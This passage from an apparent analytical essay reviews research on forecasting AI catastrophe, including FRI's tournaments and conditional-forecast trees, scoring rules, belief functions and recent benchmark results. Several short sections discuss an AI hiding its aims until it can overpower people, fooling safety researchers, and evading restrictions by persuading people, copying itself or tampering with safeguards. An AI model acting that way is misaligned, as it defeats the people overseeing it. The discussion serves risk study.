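FRI chose participants in a way that made agreement less likely. The skeptics had already given low forecasts in the 2022 tournament, where persuading others was part of the exercise, so they were less likely to include people who are easily moved by such arguments. For the concerned group, FRI wanted people who could present their case clearly, and they had probably heard many of the objections before. The choice makes sense for a project on why disagreement persists, but the result is weak evidence of how far a debate would move informed people who haven't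 yet taken a side.

Selection also makes it hard to separate people's worldviews from their social ties, because the two groups came largely from different communities. Each group expected to learn most from people on its own side changing their minds, which could be a sign of loyalty. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants treated such a change as evidence. If people whose reasoning you trust have become much more worried, they have probably learned something that would worry you too. Gus's comment fits this explanation, since he said that if alignment researchers changed their minds, his response would depend on why.

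The groups didn't behave like disciplined teams either. The concerned participants disagreed widely among themselves, and all of those who changed their forecasts moved towards the skeptics. But FRI didn't measure loyalty, and people aren't always aware of their own. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much motives other than seeking the truth contributed.

With only eleven people on each side, the project could also have missed a modest effect. If a debate like this one wins over one participant in ten, the chance that it wins over nobody in a group of eleven is 0.9¹¹, or about 31 percent. The project is therefore better evidence against frequent large changes of view than against occasional ones.

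### Do people change their minds elsewhere?

For comparison, *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey in which only about a third of the 29 scholars who responded clearly reported a change of belief. The largest group called the matter complicated, and many of them thought that each side had turned out to be right under different conditions. Those who reported no change said that the results had supported them or had been inconclusive. One scholar said that people just become a little more open-minded.

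None of the scholars who answered the survey said the results favoured the other side, and five complained that their opponents hadn't changed their views enough. That looks a lot like motivated reasoning, although people whose theories did badly may have ignored the survey, and nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied.

These scholars had an advantage over FRI's participants because they could design a study together and look at the data. Their disputes were also narrower, such as those over loss aversion or how people set goals, and none required waiting until 2100. The share who reported a change isn't comparable with FRI's results, because the survey question was whether "either of you" had shifted, and respondents answered from memory. FRI recorded numerical forecasts. Most of its participants changed their minds if any change in a forecast counts, but they didn't come close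 to agreeing.

The right facts can persuade people to give up even stubborn beliefs. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes earlier experiments in which a personalised, evidence-based conversation with an AI substantially and durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and reports that the method still works when people think they are talking to a human. But conspiracy theories usually make claims about the past that people can check, while FRI's participants had no comparable facts about 2100.

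A public event at Harvard in March 2026 moved views on AI risk more, mostly among people who knew less about it. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed attendees before and after a 13-minute talk, a 35-minute conversation and audience questions. The speaker was Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He is also one of the five alignment researchers named in FRI's question. Greg Kestin moderated the conversation and raised counterarguments.

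About 180 people attended, and 89 could be matched across both surveys. Respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 40–60 percent to 60–80 percent. The last column below treats each answer as the midpoint of its range.

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
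|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One other person had heard nothing about the subject before.) Familiarity didn't correlate significantly with people's answers before the event, so the newcomers didn't just have more room to rise because they started lower. An obvious explanation is that the arguments were new to them, while the others had already considered those arguments. This would also help explain FRI's result, since its participants knew the subject well by the end and many had known it well at the start.

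The experts' downward movement is much weaker evidence, because it comes from two people. Kestin and Soares describe it as tentative. They acknowledge that the audience chose to attend and may have felt pressure to report more worry after the talk. They argue that people who changed their estimates also tended to become more confident, which suggests genuine updating. But a persuasive speaker could produce the same pattern even with bad arguments. The speaker and the moderator wrote the paper, there was no comparison group, and nobody checked whether the changes lasted beyond the evening.

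The event also differed from FRI's project in ways that made views more likely to move. Its audience spent an hour with one advocate, while FRI's participants spent weeks with opponents who could reply. It also attracted people who were already worried, whose median starting answer was twice the concerned group's 25 percent. The survey's lowest range, "under 5 percent," covers every forecast FRI's skeptics gave, so a person who went from 0.1 to 1 percent would have counted as unchanged.

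## Can people give reliable conditional forecasts?

Both FRI projects asked people how likely an AI catastrophe would be if some other event happened first. McCaslin and colleagues say they don't know whether people answer such questions accurately. When they wrote in 2024, there was little experimental evidence on how best to ask them, and their team often found the questions hard to think through. FRI has also tried conditional trees on baseball games, where results come in quickly, but nobody can score a forecast of how likely extinction is if a warning sign appears. Researchers can at least check whether a person's answers are consistent with each other and whether the person gives similar answers when asked again.

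### Answers that don't add up

The forecasters in FRI's survey often struggled at first to give consistent answers. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of extinction from AI at 0.2 percent. He also gives a 40 percent chance that by 2030 experts will judge extinction-level pathogens feasible and cheap, and says he would raise his forecast of extinction from AI to 1 percent if they did. The chance of both events is then 40 percent of 1 percent, or 0.4 percent, which is twice the chance he gave to extinction from AI overall. Judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone is called the conjunction fallacy.

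FRI's survey prompted people to revise incoherent answers, but only once per question. If the new answers were still incoherent, FRI asked for a correction afterwards. The problem was smaller in the interviews, where one interviewee gave incoherent numbers for three events. FRI left those numbers out of its averages.

The forecaster above could make his answers consistent by lowering the 1 percent to 0.5 or less, lowering the 40 percent to 20 or less, or raising his overall forecast from 0.2 percent to at least 0.4. He can't tell from the arithmetic which number was wrong. FRI had asked for the overall forecast at the start of the survey, and respondents seem to have been unable to change it later. If thinking about pathogens had convinced him that 0.2 percent was too low, he would have had no easy way to say so.

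A reluctant correction can also distort the results. If he lowers his conditional forecast to just under 0.5 percent, he passes the check, but he now implies something he may not believe, that AI will almost never cause extinction unless experts have first reached that judgment about pathogens. The question would then score nearly 13 percent of his maximum value of information, about twice the highest average score any question got from the superforecasters.

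Molly Hickman (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, suggests treating such inconsistencies as information. She worked on the conditional trees study, and her essay and the contest at Manifest both came from her work with Agrawal. In her example, an expert gives an event a 10 percent chance, then considers a related event and finds that her answers imply 13 percent, which teaches her something about her own opinion. This would happen if she gave the related event a 40 percent chance, and the original event a 25 percent chance with it and 5 percent without it, since 0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × 5 = 13. FRI's main survey couldn't reveal such a discrepancy, because FRI calculated the forecast for the "no" branch instead of asking for it.

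Hickman's formula for informativeness uses all four numbers as given, so it treats the change from 10 to 13 percent as evidence that the indicator is informative. If the expert's forecast would be 13 percent whether or not the Red Sox won the World Series, the Red Sox question would still score 1.4 percent of the maximum, about what the pathogen question scored with FRI's superforecasters. It would be safer to show people the overall forecast their answers imply, as FRI did with its sixteen combinations, and let them settle on one figure before anyone calculates a score.

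People can give coherent answers that still change when they are asked again. FRI could compare the answers superforecasters gave in one minute with those they gave two months later, after about 20 minutes of thought.

| Correlation between the two rounds | Questions for 2030 | Later questions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the indicator | 0.37 | 0.5 |
| Forecast of extinction if it occurs | 0.2 | 0.92 |

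This is an imperfect test of reliability because the time allowed and some of the wording changed, and there was news in between. Even so, 0.2 is low for the questions that are meant to supply the earliest evidence. The 0.92 is more encouraging, but it may again depend heavily on one person's extreme answers. The superforecasters also thought the events more likely on reflection, with their average probability rising from 24 to 31 percent for the 2030 questions and from 19 to 28 percent for the later ones.

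### Signs and causes

A conditional forecast describes what someone would believe after learning that an event had happened, not what would follow if a government made it happen. FRI didn't limit its interviewees to causes of extinction or ask them which links were causal.

On average, the experts would lower their forecasts of extinction by about 40 percent if developers never had to shut down a power-seeking AI system by 2050, because the absence of shutdowns would suggest that AI systems hadn't been seeking power. A law forbidding such shutdowns would guarantee that there were none, but it wouldn't make anyone safer.

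In the question about aligned AGI, a causal reading could even reverse the advice. A superforecaster with the group's average numbers would lower a 0.25 percent forecast to 0.20 percent if no aligned AGI existed by 2070. Someone might conclude that work on aligned AGI puts people in danger. But suppose that this superforecaster's 34 percent chance of "no aligned AGI" consists of 31 points for no AGI at all and 3 points for an AGI that isn't aligned. (This split and the next two forecasts are invented.) If extinction has a 0.05 percent chance in the first case and a 1.75 percent chance in the second, the average is

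(31 × 0.05 + 3 × 1.75) / 34 = 0.20 percent

An unaligned AGI would raise the superforecaster's probability of catastrophe sevenfold, but the answer to the combined question doesn't show this because the harmless case is much more likely.

An early warning system needs only a reliable sign of catastrophe, which doesn't have to be a cause of it. Question writers can also separate the two cases by asking first whether any AGI exists and then whether it is aligned. Choosing a policy requires a forecast of its effects, and McCaslin and colleagues describe a separate stage in which forecasters estimate how much particular policies would reduce the risk and what they would cost. These questions still need careful wording, because governments are more likely to adopt strict rules when AI already looks dangerous. A forecaster might therefore give a higher risk for futures with the rules, even though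 the rules themselves reduce it.

### When a warning works

An alarming event can reveal a danger and also lead people to reduce it. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 1 percent. She thinks that if an AI accident killed a million people, the risk would be 0.5 percent after an effective response and 5 percent after a poor one. If she gives an effective response a 60 percent chance, her forecast after the accident is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 5, or 2.3 percent. If she gives it a 90 percent chance, her forecast is 0.95 percent, slightly lower than before the accident. Two people could therefore agree about how dangerous AI is and still change their forecasts in opposite directions, because one is more confident that governments would respond effectively.

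The best remedy is to include the world's response in the indicator. FRI's question about a million deaths, for example, resolves "yes" only if a panel of experts also judges, within two years, that the world's response has cut the chance of a similar incident in the next three years by less than 10 percent. This removes most of the guesswork about the response, but it makes a "no" harder to interpret, because it could mean either that the disaster never happened or that a million people died and governments then responded well.

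FRI tried another approach with an interviewee who worried about harmful AI incidents that nobody knew how to prevent and few politicians cared about. For the resulting question to resolve yes, one incident must kill at least 200 people or cause at least $2 billion in damage, and another must follow at least two years later. Verifying a second disaster is easier than judging the response to the first, but the question takes longer to resolve, and a second disaster could happen despite a serious effort to prevent it.

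### A catastrophe without warnings

In its interviews, FRI looked for increasingly strong signs of danger, which suits a catastrophe that develops visibly. An AI that hid its aims until it could overpower people might cause extinction without producing any of those signs. It might also fool the safety researchers whose confidence is one of the criteria in the question about aligned AGI.

If none of the four warning events in the superforecasters' full tree happened, their average forecast of extinction from AI would fall from 0.94 percent to about 0.28 percent. In the earlier surveys, they gave the four events average chances of 16, 39, 6 and 38 percent. If the events were independent, there would be about a 30 percent chance that none happened, and that case would account for about 9 percent of the total risk (0.3 × 0.28/0.94). The events probably overlap, which would make the share larger,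 but on these numbers it can't be more than about 18 percent.

A tree can therefore allow for a catastrophe without warnings, as long as nobody treats the absence of warnings as proof of safety. However, the fall to 0.28 percent depends on the superforecasters' belief that dangerous AI would probably reveal itself first. Years without incidents can't test this belief very well, because someone who suspects that AI systems are hiding their aims would also expect them. It would help to include indicators of capabilities that even a hidden threat would need, such as matching human experts. FRI's experts found such a question informative, though its superforecasters didn't.

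### The same words, different conditions

Hickman's doubt that one tree can serve everybody also applies to comparing people's forecasts under the same conditions, as FRI's adversarial collaboration did. She argues that people think with different "primitives", the basic concepts they use to understand the world. If a survey asks about a safety test, someone who thinks in terms of competent institutions may also take the result as a sign of how well governments will handle accidents, while someone without that concept may answer only about the test.

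The METR question had this problem even within the concerned group, where some people took a "yes" mainly as evidence about AI and others as evidence about the evaluators.

Hickman proposes that people forecast on each other's trees, which could show whether they disagree about how likely the events are, how much the events matter, or which events tend to occur together. She thinks such methods are most useful for new technologies, where experts disagree about how things work as well as about the probabilities.

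In FRI's conditional trees study, ideas passed mostly from worried experts to superforecasters. Hickman's proposal would take a lot of time, and the Manifest contest didn't test whether it helps people understand a disagreement. People would still need some shared questions, because they can't measure whether an event will narrow the gap between two sides unless both say what they would think after it.

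### One number for two kinds of uncertainty

A deeper objection is that people know too little about AI risk for a single probability to describe their opinions. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), distinguishes randomness from ignorance. He imagines that you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. A reasonable estimate of the chance of rolling a star is one in three, based on the sides you have seen. But you have seen a star on only one of the six sides, and as many as four could have one.

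Lohn calls the one in six Belief, meaning the strength of the evidence for something, and the four in six Plausibility, meaning 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it. He suggests asking experts to estimate the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe (C), the strength of the evidence against it (N), and how much is unknown (I), with the three numbers adding up to 1. Belief is then C, Plausibility is C + I, and the probability is C/(C + N), which leaves out the unknown part.

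The last two rows below are Lohn's illustration of how the two groups in FRI's adversarial collaboration could have reached their starting medians.

| | For (C) | Against (N) | Unknown (I) | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A star on the die | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.5 | 33% | 67% |
| Skeptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 50% |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% | 99.9% |

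The groups' probabilities differ by a factor of 250, but in this illustration they see equally strong evidence for a catastrophe. They disagree about the evidence against it and about how much anybody knows. Lohn infers from the real groups' arguments that they probably differed about the evidence for a catastrophe too, but nobody asked them the questions that would show whether they did.

Conditional forecasts reveal some of this ignorance, because people whose opinions rest on very little evidence should change them a lot when they get more. If an event added 0.0005 to the evidence for a catastrophe, the concerned group in the table would go from 25 to 40 percent, and the skeptics from 0.1 to 0.2 percent. The real concerned participants didn't expect their forecasts to change that easily by 2030, even with a question chosen to suit each person. Either they were less ignorant than assumed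 in the table, or they didn't expect to learn much by 2030.

Lohn's approach matters more when researchers combine several people's opinions. Suppose two independent experts are 15 and 20 percent certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of each opinion is ignorance, the combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32 percent. If each expert instead counts the rest as evidence against a catastrophe, the standard Dempster's rule gives 4.2 percent, while Yager's rule gives a Belief of 3 percent and a Plausibility of 32 percent. An ordinary average would be 17.5 percent in every case.

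Lohn concedes that having several rules with such different results is an important shortcoming. Dempster's and Yager's rules also assume independent evidence, but most AI experts have read many of the same arguments. He offers another method for evidence that is not independent. His main aim is to make clear what people mean, and he does not claim that they can estimate the strength of evidence more accurately than probabilities.

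Ranges would be simpler, and they would show which results are fragile. If the superforecaster who produced the rare shock had put its chance at "between 0.1 and 0.5 percent", the shock's score would have ranged from about 5 to 25 percent of the maximum. That might reflect what the superforecaster knew more fairly, but ranges this wide would leave the order of many indicators undecided. Plausibility has a similar weakness. It will be close to 100 percent for almost any disaster that nobody has evidence against, so a government can't use it to decide which of them deserves attention first.

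### Are simple models any use?

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask what a formal model would need before people could use it to judge whether an argument for extinction is sound. They compare this to a dispute over whether a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves. A model can be quite inaccurate and still help settle the dispute, but only if it includes the Moon's motion.

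The argument they examine is that almost any goal, if an AI pursued it to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. It says that people can't specify their values perfectly, that an AI with a slightly wrong goal would have reasons to take the world apart for resources, that people couldn't survive this, and that a powerful enough AI would get around any restrictions. A model that could test the argument needs at least the following:

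- Ideas such as "human" and "harm" can't be built in as simple labels. A model in which the AI chooses between two buttons marked "help" and "harm" assumes away the difficulty.
- The AI must be able to change or dismantle almost anything in its surroundings.
- Some outcomes must represent human extinction.
- The AI must have some way around its restrictions, such as persuading people to act for it, copying itself, tampering with the restrictions, or using effects that its designers didn't know about.

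The builders must also have tried to make the model reasonably accurate. Each requirement makes a model more complicated, and Kovarik and colleagues suspect that any model meeting all of them would be too complicated for rigorous proofs. The real world meets all the requirements, but experimenting in it might require building the dangerous AI. Kovarik and colleagues therefore raise the possibility that current scientific methods cannot show whether the danger of extinction from AI is real.

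A conditional tree would fail these requirements because "aligned", "power-seeking" and "extinction" are just labels in it, and its probabilities come from people's heads. A tree can show what a forecaster expects and whether the probabilities are coherent, but it can't show whether an AI with a slightly wrong goal would destroy its surroundings. If the forecasters have misunderstood how AI behaves, a more detailed tree will repeat the mistake in more places.

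This objection has limits too. Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether the argument is correct. They discuss only unintentionally misaligned AI with unlimited ability to pursue its goals, and such AI may never exist. They haven't proved that a suitable model must be unmanageable. They also say that a model too complicated for proofs could still be useful for experiments, and that researchers may be able to divide the question into independent parts and study each with a simpler model.

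A conditional tree divides a question into parts, but these are seldom independent because indicators overlap. Experiments on one part, such as whether AI systems copy themselves to get around a restriction, could still give forecasters better grounds for some of their estimates. Forecasters would then have to judge how the results affect the rest of the tree.

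## Does accuracy on near-term questions show who is right about catastrophe?

People can score some of the forecasts in a conditional tree within a few years. High scores on these are a reason to trust someone's catastrophe forecasts only if people who are right about the near-term events also tend to be right about what those events lead to. FRI looked for such a connection among the participants in its 2022 tournament and found almost none.

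### Which part of a tree gets a score

The chance that an indicator occurs and that AI also causes extinction is P(c) × P(U|c). Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the log penalty for a forecast of both events has two parts:

−ln P(c and U) = −ln P(c) − ln P(U|c)

Anyone can calculate the first part as soon as the indicator resolves, but calculating the second requires the answer to the ultimate question.

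Suppose two forecasters both give a 20 percent chance that by 2030 a developer will have to shut down an expensive AI system that has been seeking power. After a shutdown, one would put the chance of extinction at 3 percent and the other at 0.03 percent.

| Log penalty | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| In 2030, if there has been a shutdown | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| In 2030, if there hasn't | 0.22 | 0.22 |
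| Added in 2100 after a shutdown, if people survive | 0.03 | 0.0003 |
| Added after a shutdown, if AI causes extinction | 3.5 | 8.1 |

The two have identical scores in 2030 whatever happens. Their hundredfold disagreement affects their scores only in the last two rows, and the difference is large only in the row where no one would survive to record it.

A second indicator, due in 2050, would add a middle term for the chance of the second event given the first. That term is valuable because it tests what a forecaster expected the first event to lead to. But the last term stays unscored however many indicators come before it. A tree also contains forecasts for branches that never happen. In the conditional trees study, each superforecaster who rated the sixteen combinations gave a conditional forecast of extinction for every one. Only one combination can come true, so the other fifteen forecasts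 will go untested even if somebody keeps records until 2100.

Scoring intermediate forecasts often wouldn't settle disagreements about AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the skeptical and concerned groups largely agreed about how capable AI will be by 2100, but their forecasts of catastrophe were still more than a hundredfold apart. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* (2026) describes another case. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expects very capable AI much sooner than Ege Erdil, who co-founded the company Mechanize. A crucial difference between them is how much they think progress on benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) reveals about progress towards AI that can do everything, and scoring their benchmark forecasts wouldn't settle that question.

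### When the groups expect different things

An indicator's outcome can favour one group's forecast if the groups gave it different probabilities. In the survey by McCaslin and colleagues, the superforecasters gave a 32 percent chance that a leading lab's AI would behave deceptively by 2030, and the experts gave 66 percent. A yes would favour the experts' forecast by 66 to 32, and a no would favour the superforecasters' by 68 to 34, so the ratio is about 2 to 1 either way. The table applies the same arithmetic to other indicators due by 2030.

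| Indicator | Superforecasters | Experts | A yes favours | A no favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leading lab's AI behaves deceptively | 32% | 66% | Experts, 2.1 to 1 | Superforecasters, 2.0 to 1 |
| Administrative disempowerment | 16% | 37% | Experts, 2.3 to 1 | Superforecasters, 1.3 to 1 |
| AI makes purchases on its own at large scale | 35% | 54% | Experts, 1.5 to 1 | Superforecasters, 1.4 to 1 |
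| Extinction-level pathogens judged feasible and cheap | 39% | 25% | Superforecasters, 1.6 to 1 | Experts, 1.2 to 1 |
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years | 33% | 17% | Superforecasters, 1.9 to 1 | Experts, 1.2 to 1 |

These ratios are based on only about five experts per question. If one of five had answered 30 percent instead of 90 percent on the deception question, the experts' average would have been 54 percent and the first ratio would have been 1.7.

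Not every sign of fast AI progress favours the worried side. On the revenue question, the experts thought rapid growth less likely than the superforecasters did, so rapid growth would count against the experts. If a lab's AI behaves deceptively and revenue also keeps doubling, the two results almost cancel out (2.06 × 17/33 is about 1.06), assuming they are independent.

So far the ratios compare forecasts of the indicators only. Carrying them over to extinction requires a further assumption, that each group's forecasts are right or wrong as a package. Imagine an observer who trusts the two groups equally. She averages their forecasts of extinction, 16.8 and 0.25 percent, and gets 8.5 percent. If a lab's AI then behaves deceptively, her trust in the experts rises to 0.66/(0.66 + 0.32), or 67 percent. The experts' own forecast would rise to about 18.5 percent and the superforecasters' to 0.8,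 going by their average relative risks. Her new forecast is

0.67 × 18.5 + 0.33 × 0.8 ≈ 12.7 percent

If she had kept her trust equal, she would have reached 9.6 percent. So nearly three quarters of the increase comes from her trusting the experts more about extinction because they were right about deception. Someone who thinks a person could easily be right about deceptive AI and wrong about whether it kills everybody should stay close to 9.6 percent.

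Accuracy on near-term questions can clearly fail to show who is right about catastrophe. The adversarial collaboration asked whether the US government would require testing of AI systems, and the median forecast was 80 percent in the concerned group and 10 percent among the skeptics. A yes would favour the concerned group by 8 to 1 and a no would favour the skeptics by 4.5 to 1, so this question separates the groups better than anything in the table. But neither group's median participant thought the answer mattered for catastrophe, so the result would mostly show which group better understands American politics.

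The METR question is a better candidate because it concerns abilities that might be dangerous. The concerned group's median forecast was 25 percent and the skeptics' was 1 percent, so a yes would favour the concerned group by 25 to 1, while a no would favour the skeptics by only 1.3 to 1. A yes would show that the skeptics had misjudged how soon such abilities would arrive, though they might still be right that people can control AI systems that have them.

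If the questions were independent and each separated the groups as well as the deception question does, it would take about twelve of them, on average, to produce 20-to-1 evidence for one group over the other. That is far more practical than watching 83 worlds for a century each. But real indicators of AI progress tend to rise and fall together, so the questions are unlikely to be independent, and the answers would only show which group forecasts indicators better.

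### The resolved questions from 2022

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-range questions had resolved, and FRI published a comparison of forecasts and outcomes, which it announced in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. (FRI now counts 172 questions in the tournament, presumably because it treats the separate dates and parts of the 59 original questions as questions of their own.)

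Experts and superforecasters both badly underestimated AI progress. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability each group assigned to the actual results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The last column divides the experts' figure by the superforecasters'.

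| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

The rapid improvement of large language models produced all four results, so they are not independent. Multiplying the ratios as if they were would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. Treating the results as a single surprise and comparing the averages gives 2.5 to 1. The right number lies somewhere between, and even 2.5 to 1 should make people more hesitant to rely on superforecasters for the speed of AI progress.

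Despite their advantage on AI, the experts weren't more accurate than the superforecasters overall, even in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

On climate technology, the superforecasters were more accurate than the experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts seem to have expected faster technological change than the superforecasters on both subjects, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and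 less accurate on climate. So their better AI forecasts may owe less to a special understanding of AI than readers might infer from the table.

Individually, neither the superforecasters nor the experts could beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, and the simple rules predict both well. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was probably enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

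Questions about disasters that don't happen can do little to separate people who worry about disasters from people who don't. Suppose twenty such questions are scored with the log rule. Someone who gave each disaster a 1 percent chance gets a total penalty of 0.20, and someone who gave each 0.1 percent gets 0.02. On a single surprise like the Olympiad gold, with forecasts of 8.6 and 2.3 percent, the more skeptical person's penalty is 1.3 larger, about seven times the difference on all twenty non-events. Who looks more accurate can therefore depend on the few surprises that occurred.

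The Forecasting Research Institute then checked whether the more accurate participants held different views about the long run. The correlations between short-range accuracy and forecasts of risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute concludes that accuracy so far provides limited evidence about whose long-range forecasts to believe.

Accuracy and worry could still be related, because scores from 38 questions are noisy and noise hides correlations. If three quarters of the variation in scores were luck, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and worry would appear as only 0.15, about the smallest value that would be significant even if all 169 participants had answered every question. The scores also combine several subjects. Someone who was right about language models and wrong about hydrogen gets a middling score, although the first result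 is surely more relevant to extinction from AI. A separate test for AI wouldn't be very convincing either, because it would rest on four results that mostly reflect the same development.

The superforecasters' own answers give a rough guide to how much their mistakes about AI progress should change anyone's view of their extinction forecast. In the later survey, they a little more than quadrupled that forecast when they assumed AGI by 2070. Someone who started from their 0.38 percent and accepted the rest of their reasoning, but was certain of AGI by then, would end up somewhat above 1.5 percent. The AI experts' median was 3 percent without any such assumption. Correcting the superforecasters' timing could therefore reduce the gap from a factor of about eight to a factor of nearly two. Timing would explain much less of the disagreement in the adversarial collaboration, because the skeptics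 there already expected very capable AI this century.

The next batch of questions from the tournament resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on the dangers of advanced AI, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent, so a yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters only very slightly. FRI plans to check again whether people who forecast accurately over five to eight years hold systematically different views about existential risk.

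### What the expert panel adds

FRI has started a much larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. Its experts don't represent the worried experts in the earlier studies. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that most of the panel's forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' claims about imminent superintelligence.

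They also find that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between people and the other half from each person's own uncertainty. That limits how much one result can show, because fast progress doesn't refute an expert who expected slow progress but gave some probability to fast progress.

The panel's early forecasts of AI capabilities have again been too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey from the end of 2025 in which the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14 percent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent. A reader pointed out under the post that the set contained only 15 problems. The four previous leaders had each solved one, for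 a total of three different problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The forecast was clearly too low, but the gain that experts had expected to take until 2030 was only a few problems.

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters about METR's time horizon, which measures the length of software task that an AI system can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task would take a human expert. The record at an 80 percent success rate was 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. More than four fifths of the increase that the median expert expected by December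 had happened by 8 May.

That result is substantial evidence about the speed of AI progress, but it doesn't show which group forecasts it better, because the two medians were almost the same. The groups did differ on when an AI system would manage eight-hour tasks at the same success rate. The superforecasters said 2028 and the experts said 2030, so the usual pattern, in which experts expect faster progress, doesn't hold on every question.

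The superforecasters' views have also shifted. FRI asked panelists to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is comparable to credit cards, 8 to electricity, 9 to agriculture and 10 to the rise of humans. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the average among people who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The gap between the groups roughly halved in nine months, in sharp contrast with the debates about extinction. A bigger impact is not necessarily a worse one, however, and about 70 percent of the superforecasters and 58 percent of the experts expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive.

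The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) wants to identify the panelists who did best on questions like the programming one and see what they believe about other subjects. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* introduces a later survey that asks the panel how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity, so FRI will be able to compare panelists' accuracy with their beliefs about catastrophe.

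Some of the panel's questions need careful reading before anyone scores them. FRI first presented one early result as a 23 percent probability that AI would progress rapidly by 2030. The question had asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that a rapid scenario best matched the facts, and 23 percent was the average answer. FRI changed the wording after readers objected, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP* (2025). A forecaster could expect a 23 percent share because she is sure that about a quarter of the panel will choose that scenario, or because she sees a 23 percent chance that everyone will. Those are different beliefs about AI, and scoring her answer would partly measure how well she predicts her colleagues' judgments.

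### Worried forecasters with good scores

The Epoch AI report covers a survey of 421 people who forecast AI progress during 2025. Three quarters of them thought there was more than a 10 percent chance that AI able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Half expected such AI by 2030.

| End of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
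|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

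Their benchmark forecasts were quite good, so people who fear catastrophe can evidently forecast AI progress well. But even this unusually bullish group expected only about half the revenue the companies reached, and it overestimated how much the public would worry. Comparing the group directly with the 2022 superforecasters would be unfair, because the superforecasters had to look about three years ahead and made their forecasts before ChatGPT came out.

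Within the group, people who expected all-purpose AI by 2030 averaged −0.014 on the benchmark questions, and people who expected it later averaged 0.059, on a scale where individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. Epoch AI found no significant difference (p = 0.39). So a year of results didn't favour either side on when transformative AI will arrive, which is a much nearer question than whether humans go extinct by 2100.

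### Does skill last over long horizons?

Accuracy on near-term questions is plausibly some evidence of who is right about catastrophe. Good forecasters look up how often similar things have happened, notice when their probabilities don't add up and change their minds in small steps. These habits remain useful when the date is far away. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could tell 300 days ahead what would happen from what wouldn't as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

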